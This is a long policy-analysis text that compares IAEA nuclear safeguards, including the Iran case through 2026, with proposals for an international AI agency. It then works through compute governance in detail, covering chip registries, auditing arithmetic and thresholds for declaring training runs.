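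The Board waited while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, three and a half years after the opposition group's disclosure. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and, when it refused, imposed several rounds of sanctions up to 2010, but Iran kept enriching. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France disclosed another enrichment plant, which Iran was building inside a mountain at Fordow.

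In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment. For 15 years, it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, in gas form. The limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb if it stopped complying, from two or three months to about a year. In exchange, the other parties lifted sanctions.

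The agreement gave inspectors more access than they have almost anywhere else. Iran again applied the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could follow uranium from the ore mills onwards and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret plant would have needed its own supply of uranium and parts. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, it had 14 days to settle the matter with the agency. A commission of the parties then had seven days to decide, and Iran had three days to comply. The commission needed only five of its eight votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this monitoring at €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions.

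The drafters also ensured that a Security Council veto could not block the return of sanctions. If any party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. A veto of that vote would therefore restore the sanctions.

### How the agreement fell apart

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was within the limits. The Trump administration objected that the agreement did not restrict Iran's missiles or its part in regional conflicts, and some critics thought Iran could still cheat in secret. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran kept complying for a time, then complied less as US sanctions grew. It exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level in mid-2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to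 the centrifuge workshops, and that April it began enriching to 60 per cent.

The agency could still count the uranium at declared plants but no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran owned. In 2024 Grossi complained that Iran had barred enrichment experts from the inspection team. The agency was also making no progress on an inquiry into uranium traces its inspectors had found at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate with this inquiry since 2019 amounted to non-compliance.

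Israel attacked the next day and kept bombing until 24 June. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, and the rest was an estimate. The agency has had no figure for Iran's stock since.

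In Cairo that September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on steps towards renewed inspections. Later that month, UN sanctions returned under the 2015 agreement's procedure for restoring them. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran. In February 2026, commercial satellite images showed the agency regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to see inside but was not given access. Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency once more halted its work there.

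Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iranian sites almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). By mid-November 2026 they had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which they had last reported visiting in September. In a report of 13 November, the agency wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started.

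Iran blames the attackers for the lost monitoring. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. He has also called safe access to the bombed sites materially impossible. That argument is serious for collapsed tunnels and damaged halls, but it explains less about why, in the spring of 2026, inspectors also could not visit most of the 13 declared facilities that the agency lists as untouched by the June 2025 strikes.

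The attacks create a problem for any future inspectorate. A government that declares its sites to the agency may fear that an enemy will also learn where they are. Israel and the United States had their own intelligence about Iran and did not need the IAEA's files to find Natanz. But a government that expects to be bombed whatever it declares has less reason to declare anything.

### From the Board to the Security Council

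The IAEA can punish a country only by withdrawing its help and suspending the country's membership rights. Under Article XII.C of its Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Council can then order sanctions or authorise force if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France vetoes it.

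Despite the word "shall", the Board decides when a failure is serious enough to count as non-compliance, and it has also chosen when to report it. After finding Iran non-compliant in June 2025, the Board put off the report at successive meetings for 15 months. The UK Government and its partners told the Board that the delay was meant to give Iran time to change course. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considered action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China hold vetoes there.

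The record of earlier reports is mixed.

| Board's report | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Condemned the breach; an embargo and ceasefire inspections were already in place |
| Romania, 1992 | Nothing; the new government had itself disclosed a small experiment by the old one |
| North Korea, 1993 | Called on it to comply, without sanctions |
| North Korea, 2003 | Nothing binding until its missile and bomb tests in 2006 |
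| Libya, 2004 | Welcomed its decision to give up its weapons programme |
| Iran, 2006 | Ordered it to stop enrichment, then imposed sanctions |
| Syria, 2011 | Nothing |

Only the 2006 report on Iran led fairly directly to new sanctions, when Russia and China were willing to vote for them. Those sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion piece, sees little reason to expect the same votes now. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the new referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The referral may still matter outside the Council, because governments that want to impose their own sanctions can point to a formal finding.

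### A Saudi agreement without the Additional Protocol

In November 2026 the IAEA's Board was considering an inspection text for a planned nuclear cooperation deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia. The deal leaves out the Additional Protocol. The Jerusalem Post reported that the text would let inspectors go anywhere on a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. They would gain no new right to visit undeclared places. The deal does not bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel, but it restricts both to sites covered by the inspection text. The US Congress had not yet approved the deal.

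Grossi called the terms "very satisfactory" but said he would like every country to have the protocol. He was then a candidate for UN Secretary-General and needed the United States at least not to oppose him. That does not make his judgment wrong, and the two-hour rule is useful at a declared plant. But Iraq hid its programme in places that inspectors did not see. If Saudi Arabia did the same, the agency would have to request a special inspection, which North Korea refused in 1993. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that his country will build nuclear weapons if Iran does.

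The deal also weakens a standard that the agency spent years trying to make universal. When the leading sponsor of inspections accepts a weaker standard from a partner, other governments can ask for the same terms.

### Has the IAEA failed?

Sceptics say the model has already failed in the cases that mattered. *How effective was the IAEA?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that the agency took years to set up, that the United States bypassed it in 1958 by accepting the European nuclear community's own safeguards, and that North Korea left when it wanted a bomb. More recently, Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model*, which summarises a Foreign Affairs analysis, warned that the comparison with AI relies on too optimistic a view of nuclear control. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*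 (2024) comes close to that view when it describes a nuclear regime that prevents misuse and shares the benefits broadly.

Officials in Tehran complain instead that inspection is unequal. Mehr News Agency's *IAEA failed to back peaceful use of nuclear energy* quotes Iran's president as saying that "the bomb is in Israel, while the inspectors are in Iran". The inequality is real, since Israel stayed out of the NPT. A system that inspects only the states that sign will look unjust to many people, even when it works as its drafters intended.

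Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejects the comparison with AI but defends the IAEA. It calls the agency's safeguards "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, and credits the agency with helping to reverse violations everywhere but in North Korea, "including thus far in Iran". The judgement on Iran has aged badly, but the broader defence still holds. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and of these only North Korea had accepted comprehensive safeguards before acquiring its weapons.

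Other pressures besides inspections helped keep the number of nuclear powers small, so the small number does not prove that inspections work. It would be hard to find a country that abandoned the bomb because of inspections alone. Taiwan and South Korea dropped weapons projects in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, on which both relied for their defence. South Africa gave up its bombs as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. War ended Iraq's programme, and Libya gave up its own after years of sanctions, secret talks with Britain and the United States, and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts.

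Inspectors also got many of their leads from others. Iranian exiles disclosed Natanz, US satellites found the North Korean waste sites, and a defection prompted Iraq to admit its plan for the reactor fuel. Inspectors most clearly caught a government by their own methods in North Korea, where they found evidence of repeated plutonium separation. Elsewhere, they mainly turned accusations from interested parties into findings that other governments could accept or, in Iraq in 2003, showed that an accusation was wrong.

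Inspections probably also made cheating harder and more expensive. Iraq could not openly use its declared sites, so it put up separate buildings to hide its calutrons, an expensive enrichment technology that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Each extra site or supplier gives spies and customs officers another chance to notice something. The well-known cases understate what inspectors achieve, by an unknown amount, because a government that decides against a weapon to avoid these difficulties leaves no record of it.

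### What Wasil takes from these cases for AI

Wasil and colleagues consider inspection essential to any agreement on AI. They contrast the IAEA with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and under which the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. But the IAEA's inspectors also missed Iraq's programme, so the two differ less in detecting secret programmes than in what can happen after someone exposes them. Once someone had pointed to Natanz, the IAEA had the right to go there and take samples.

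In his own essay, Wasil also argues that enforcement depends on the major powers, any of which can leave an agreement, as the United States did in 2018. He adds that no agreement should count on constant compliance, so an AI agreement should aim to gain time for safety research rather than to stop advanced AI forever. He suggests that a joint international laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years. The nuclear cases suggest shorter periods when the inspected country is hostile. North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted eight years, and Iran kept fully to the 2015 limits for about three and a half. Wasil wrote in 2024 that the Iran agreement had not fully dissolved, but it since has.

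In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage hopes for a more modest arrangement in which governments agree on minimum standards of safety and security and audit everyone with very large amounts of compute against them. Developers would then know that their rivals were meeting at least these standards, and could be more cautious themselves. He takes Iran as a reminder that conflict can break out even where most countries agree most of the time.

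If an AI agency relied on the Security Council for enforcement, as the IAEA does, the United States and China could each veto any measure against itself. Most of the leading AI developers are based in those two countries. The IAEA has seldom faced this problem. Iraq, North Korea and Iran had no veto, and the Council still often failed to act against them.

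## What an AI agency would be asked to do

How much the IAEA's enforcement problem would affect an AI agency depends on the agency's mandate. An agency that only published research would hardly need the Security Council, while one that banned large training runs would need someone to enforce the ban, possibly over the objections of the United States or China. Proposed mandates differ widely. From least to most intrusive, the agency might assess the science, set standards, monitor data centres, license large training runs, build advanced AI itself, or enforce a ban.

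### Two catalogues of institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) lists eight functions that an international body could perform and groups them into four institutions. Its eleven authors include Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and three people from Google DeepMind. A Commission on Frontier AI would have one function, building agreement among experts about opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and help governments apply them. It might also monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it. An AI Safety Project would gather researchers to work on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse.

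Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the wider literature in *International AI Institutions* (2023) and found seven models. Two of these, a political forum where governments agree on norms and a body that responds to emergencies, have no separate category in Ho and colleagues' scheme. The table matches both lists to the possible mandates.

| Mandate | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos |
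|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building |
| Set standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation |
| Monitor sites | Advanced AI Governance Organization, possibly | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
| License training runs | Advanced AI Governance Organization, possibly | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
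| Develop AI jointly | Frontier AI Collaborative; AI Safety Project (safety research only) | International joint research |
| Prohibit some AI development | No institution | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
| Spread access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access |
| Respond to emergencies | No institution | Stabilisation and emergency response |

Both catalogues put monitoring and licensing in the same institution, although the two jobs require very different knowledge.

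### What the agency would have to know

A scientific panel could work mostly from published papers. The 234 authors of a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers. But Ho and colleagues found little comparable research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and the best evidence about an unreleased model is usually inside the company that built it. A panel without access to that evidence would tend to describe outdated models. Still, governments accept a mandate to review research more easily than any other. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, has overseen reports of this kind for the international AI summits, and the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

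To write standards, the agency would have to know which precautions reduce harm. Developers and national AI safety institutes have most of that knowledge, and it goes out of date quickly. International bodies usually take years to agree on a standard, while a frontier model can become widely available and outdated within a year. Ho and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of countries may have to deal with urgent risks first. The agency could leave enforcement to national regulators and certify the governments that enforce the standards properly.

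Monitoring is the closest match to nuclear safeguards. It requires more knowledge of chips than of models. Inspectors would need permission to enter, though, and Ho and colleagues expect governments to find it harder to agree as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

A licensing body would have to judge a training run before it starts. Nuclear regulators can ask for calculations of how a reactor will behave, because engineers understand the physics. Belfield points out that people often learn what an AI system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. He proposes requiring developers to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and testing the model during and after training. Officials could use the safety case to check whether the developer guards its computers well and has a plan for stopping the run. But they would mostly be guessing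 about the model's future abilities, so a licence would depend heavily on the amount of compute as a stand-in for danger.

An agency that built frontier AI would need to know everything a leading developer knows. That knowledge would let it judge other developers' models expertly, but would also make it another target for spies. An agency that enforced a ban would have the hardest task, because it would have to show that nobody anywhere was doing the forbidden work. IAEA inspectors who suspect hidden nuclear work can look for uranium particles, but a new training method may leave no evidence except a researcher's notes.

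### Access in return for inspection

The IAEA's two tasks amount to a trade in which a country accepts inspectors and gets help with nuclear technology. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) discusses what AI governance can learn from this arrangement.

The trade made sense in the nuclear case because the countries that wanted the technology were often the ones whose plants others wanted to inspect. In AI the two groups hardly overlap. Other governments would most want to inspect the United States and China, which already have frontier developers and do not need an agency to give them access. Most of the countries that would welcome access have very little to inspect. The trade best suits countries in between, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which import large numbers of chips and could one day host frontier training.

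It is also uncertain what the agency could offer these countries. Access to models is a weak incentive, since anyone with an internet connection can use many capable models and download some of them. The agency could add something only by sharing what developers withhold, and developers may withhold a model because it is dangerous. The agency could keep the model on its own servers and cut off a member that broke the rules, which is easier than taking back a reactor. But Ho and colleagues warn that poorer countries often lack the infrastructure, training and local businesses to benefit from models they can access.

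Help with safety is useful, but it would not persuade many governments to accept inspectors. Ho and colleagues want the proposed AI Safety Project to publish its safety findings for use around the world, so a country that refused inspection could read them too. They suggest the project could license its other inventions cheaply to members, as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does with its technology.

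Compute is the best equivalent to nuclear assistance. Few companies can make advanced chips, and a buyer who wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying them, so a supplier that stops deliveries can expect the buyer to fall behind within a few years. The agency would own no chips, however, so it would depend on the governments of chip-making countries to withhold exports when it reported a breach.

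Promotion can also work against inspection. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Law and Ho cite a 2009 study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that countries receiving civil nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes, and a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which reported a link between weapons programmes and the IAEA's own technical assistance. Countries that already wanted a bomb may have sought more aid, so the studies do not settle how much the aid itself contributed.

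An agency responsible for an industry's growth may also hesitate to find fault with it. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave regulation to a separate commission, partly because critics thought the old one was too close to the industry. The conflict could be sharper for AI, because many people who want an agency think the technology is already moving too fast, and an agency with the IAEA's mandate would have a legal duty to "accelerate and enlarge" AI's contribution to the world.

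There is a practical case for having one agency both promote AI and inspect it, despite the conflict between those roles. If the agency only inspected, most member states would pay for it and get nothing they could show their voters. Its charter could reduce the conflict by limiting promotion to particular uses, such as crop forecasting or medical diagnosis, and leaving the building of more powerful general models to others.

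### Belfield's inspectorate and chip treaty

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would keep the dual mandate. It would set safety standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and access, under a charter that closely follows Article II of the IAEA's Statute. Belfield wants it to ensure that developers build frontier AI safely and securely, not to hold the technology back.

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that the agency would grow out of work governments had already started. National AI safety institutes would test new models, then share data and agree on methods. Governments would turn those methods into common standards at their AI summits. The agency would first check company documents against the standards, then try out remote monitoring, and finally send auditors to the largest data centres. Belfield thinks this last step could take a long time, since the IAEA did not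 have its model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s.

A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give governments a reason to cooperate. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the NPT, which lets members export nuclear material, and the equipment to process it, only if safeguards will apply to the material. To enforce the export ban, chip companies would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record every sale in a registry. Random audits would follow, and later the chips might report their location or stop working without regular permission. A country that fell out of compliance could regain its supply by correcting the breach.

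Belfield argues that chips suit this treatment even better than nuclear equipment does. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item that nuclear exporters control, whereas only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making an AI chip. He projected that the largest training run of 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Very few companies could afford that, and none could easily hide it. Chatham House objected that AI is too intangible for IAEA methods to work. Belfield accepts that a finished model is intangible, but replies that training one takes a great deal of equipment and power.

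Belfield also warns that export limits encourage smuggling and research into training with fewer chips, and that countries outside the agreement may resent it as another division into haves and have-nots. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* takes smuggling more seriously than Belfield does, citing reports that large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips have reached China despite US export controls. Belfield also assumed that national rules would keep getting stricter, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the rules he built on, a US executive order that required developers to report large training runs.

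The treaty's bigger weakness is that it would have the least leverage over China and the United States, the two countries with the most advanced developers. Belfield expects China to stay out, at least at first, and China already faces chip controls that it is trying to escape by making its own chips. The United States would be a leading member, and its companies design most of the chips. Taiwan could in theory refuse to make chips for American firms, and the Netherlands could refuse to supply the machines for making them, but it is hard to imagine either doing so to a country it depends on for security. The agreement would thus work best on middle-sized importers.

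### One laboratory for the world

Other proposals are modeled on a laboratory, usually CERN. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* names Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, as a supporter of the idea. According to Peace Research Center Prague, a UN advisory body wanted a "distributed-CERN" spread over many countries. The AI Safety Project of Ho and colleagues would study safety alongside companies without restricting what they build.

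Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world with permission to develop advanced AI. Member governments would ban everyone else from training runs above a compute limit and would require cloud companies to block such runs. The proposed limit is 10^24 FLOP. Smaller, specialised models would remain legal. The consortium's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded.

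CERN is a poor precedent for MAGIC, which would have a legal monopoly and keep much of its work secret, with isolated computers, background checks, and prison for staff who leaked classified information. No law stops another country from building a particle collider, and CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results. In these respects MAGIC would be more like the wartime US atomic bomb project. The MAGIC proposal cites that project as proof that a large project can keep a secret, but does not mention the Soviet spies inside it.

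Hausenloy and colleagues admit several difficulties. A single laboratory may make slower progress on safety than many competing ones, so they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. A method that makes a small, safe model more capable could do the same for a large, unsafe one, so the laboratory would have to vet its findings before sharing them, even with members. Broad membership is meant to make the monopoly fair but conflicts with security, so they would let all countries join the ban but far fewer take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then have to rely on a promise to share the benefits later. Hausenloy and colleagues also leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

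*Taking control* (2023) describes a second version of the plan, in which the laboratory would help prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. The laboratory would then police its own potential competitors. Governments would need someone else to check the laboratory, but there might be no outsiders left with enough experience of advanced models to do it.

### The plan to own atomic energy

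Governments have discussed an international monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. A group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity company, did most of the work. The group included Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

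The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published that March, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium ores, run every plant that could make bomb material, and carry out the research on explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in hospitals, under licence. The report rejected a ban that relied on inspectors alone. If countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, the consultants reasoned, inspectors would have to work out whether each one was for electricity or bombs, and the owners would have a strong incentive to mislead them.

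Under this plan an inspector who found a private uranium mine would not have to prove what it was for, because the mine itself would break the rules. The consultants also thought that an agency that only policed would fail to attract good scientists, and that people who did not work at the frontier of the field would not recognise new ways to cheat. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would have clear warning and plants of their own.

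Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months. He refused to give up the veto. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the US approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union blocked the plan in the Security Council and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

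Moscow had several reasons to refuse. The plan would have stopped Soviet work on a bomb while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet government expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the authority, and it did not want foreigners running mines and factories on Soviet territory. Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, so probably no version of the plan would have satisfied him.

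These reasons apply unevenly to AI. No country has a monopoly on frontier models like the one the United States had on the bomb, so a halt today would be less one-sided, but a government that was behind could still suspect the leader of trying to preserve its own advantage. The objection to a hostile majority applies almost unchanged, since China would have little reason to trust a laboratory in which US allies had most of the votes. The objection to foreigners on home soil also applies, because data centres hold customers' records and company secrets as well as AI models.

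An international authority would find it harder to own all the dangerous equipment now than in 1946. The US government owned the American bomb plants then, and uranium had few other important uses. Private companies own most of today's AI data centres, and the same chips can train a frontier model or answer customers' questions, so an AI authority would have to take over a good part of the computer industry. MAGIC avoids this by leaving the chips with their owners and outlawing only certain uses. However, an inspector who found a data centre would still have to find out what its chips were being used for, so the discovery would reveal much less than finding a secret uranium mine under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

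### A treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a ban, with a full draft treaty and commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose researchers expect that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The ban would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. The treaty would limit training as follows.

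| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring; only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is well below the amount of compute developers already use to train models. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Belfield's figure, twenty times the limit, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods get more out of the same compute each year.

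Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find all clusters above that size. At the 40 per cent efficiency common in training, 16 H100s would need about five years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so cheating with an unmonitored cluster would be slow. The rule is weaker against further training of existing models, because the same 16 chips could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit for such training in about six months.

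The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea, but they consider it unavoidable here. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, could match a run of 10^24 FLOP today. Inspectors would look for forbidden research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

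A Coalition Technical Body would run the system under an Executive Council, which would at first have two members, the United States and China. Each country could veto the technical body's decisions, and inspectors from both would have to approve every monitored training run in writing. The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another member finds suspicious. Since the council acts by consensus, either country could apparently block a visit to its own territory. The proposal relies on each side's own spies and satellites to make up for this.

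A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same training limits but proposes a very different agency. Its International Superintelligence Agency would have a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, which could order a challenge inspection by simple majority. That would make inspections harder to block, but the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted. The two texts would forbid nearly the same things, which suggests that it is easier to agree on what to forbid than on who should be in charge.

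Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and write that the political will for the agreement does not exist, so they also describe smaller steps that could lead up to it. The treaty would mean giving up useful AI systems and the US lead, and governments could abuse its surveillance powers, though Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence is more likely to end in tyranny. They think the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but less well if new methods needed fewer chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated both points when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July.

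Timing also matters because the treaty mainly limits training, on the assumption that the models already in use are safe enough. If one of them could do much of the work of AI research, or cause a catastrophe by itself, inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive.

Scher and colleagues also worry about breakout time. Because their draft treaty leaves the chips in place, a government that broke it would already have the equipment and might reach superintelligence before others could react. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against that because they wanted people to keep the AI they already use. They rely on inspectors to notice a breach early and on other governments to act on it.

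## Counting chips and computing power

Nearly every design for an AI agency that goes beyond research and standards depends on counting compute, from Belfield's chip treaty to MIRI's proposed ban. Chips are the easiest input to a frontier model to count, because a developer can copy data and training methods in minutes but has to buy each H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2025.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who oppose the nuclear comparison, write in AI Frontiers that few companies make AI chips. Nvidia dominates chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. According to Belfield, the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so an agency could ignore the chips in phones, cars and laptops.

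Most of this computing power is in two countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. An agency could therefore cover about nine-tenths of the total through agreements with two governments. If the United States refused, however, the agency could cover only about a quarter.

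### From the factory to the data centre

Belfield thinks his chip registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could halt large training runs worldwide. It would track chips and also the machines and materials for making them, so that nobody could equip an undeclared factory.

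Each country would account for its chips the way states account for nuclear material, adding what it produced or imported and subtracting what it exported or scrapped. Inspectors could compare the figures with factory output, customs records and the purchases of large cloud companies. If a chip disappeared, its last registered holder would be accountable for it, which would give every seller a reason to check its buyers.

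Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier training run needs so many chips. The arithmetic supports him. If the registry listed 5 million chips and someone had diverted 7,900 of them, auditors who looked for 1,900 chips chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

Inspectors would find it harder to tell diverted chips from chips missing for innocent reasons. They can count chips one by one, unlike plutonium in a tank, but chips break. If owners scrapped 1 per cent of the 5 million chips in a year, that would be 50,000, and a dishonest operator could report working chips as scrap. Inspectors would have to see the scrapped chips or watch workers destroy them. The agency would also have to trace chips sold before the registry opened, mostly from old sales records, though these chips would matter less as they aged.

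A registry could also use the chips themselves to check their location. In a method Belfield describes, a server sends a chip a coded request and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 km of the server. A smuggler who hasn't copied the chip's secret key cannot make a distant chip seem near, because he can delay its reply but not speed it up.

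A record of who owns chips does not show who uses them, since many developers rent them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require cloud companies to check the identity and plans of any customer who wanted more than a set amount of compute, as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. Owners of large data centres would declare each site and its capacity. Developers would declare each large training run before it began, including its size, location and dates.

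The agency could then compare the declarations. If a site with 100,000 H100s declared a single run of 10^25 FLOP in a month, that would account for about three days of work, and the operator would have to explain the rest of the month. Inspectors would need to visit the site or monitor it remotely to check the explanation.

### Which sites to declare

To decide which sites owners must declare, the agency has to start from the size of training run it wants to know about. Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP had emerged as a standard line for extra scrutiny. At the usual 40 per cent efficiency, an H100 does 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The time one chip would need is therefore:

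**10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days**

The run thus takes 2.9 million chip-days, and more chips shorten it in proportion.

| Chips in use | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

About 7,900 chips could finish the larger run in a year. To know about every site capable of this, an agency would have to require declarations from all sites with at least that many chips, or set a lower threshold if it thought a developer might wait longer than a year. To catch runs of 10^25 FLOP, it would need a threshold of about 790 chips.

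The smuggling that Horowitz and Kahn mention is already large enough to matter on this scale. Gomes reports that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, which would take 19 months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP but only two months for one of 10^25.

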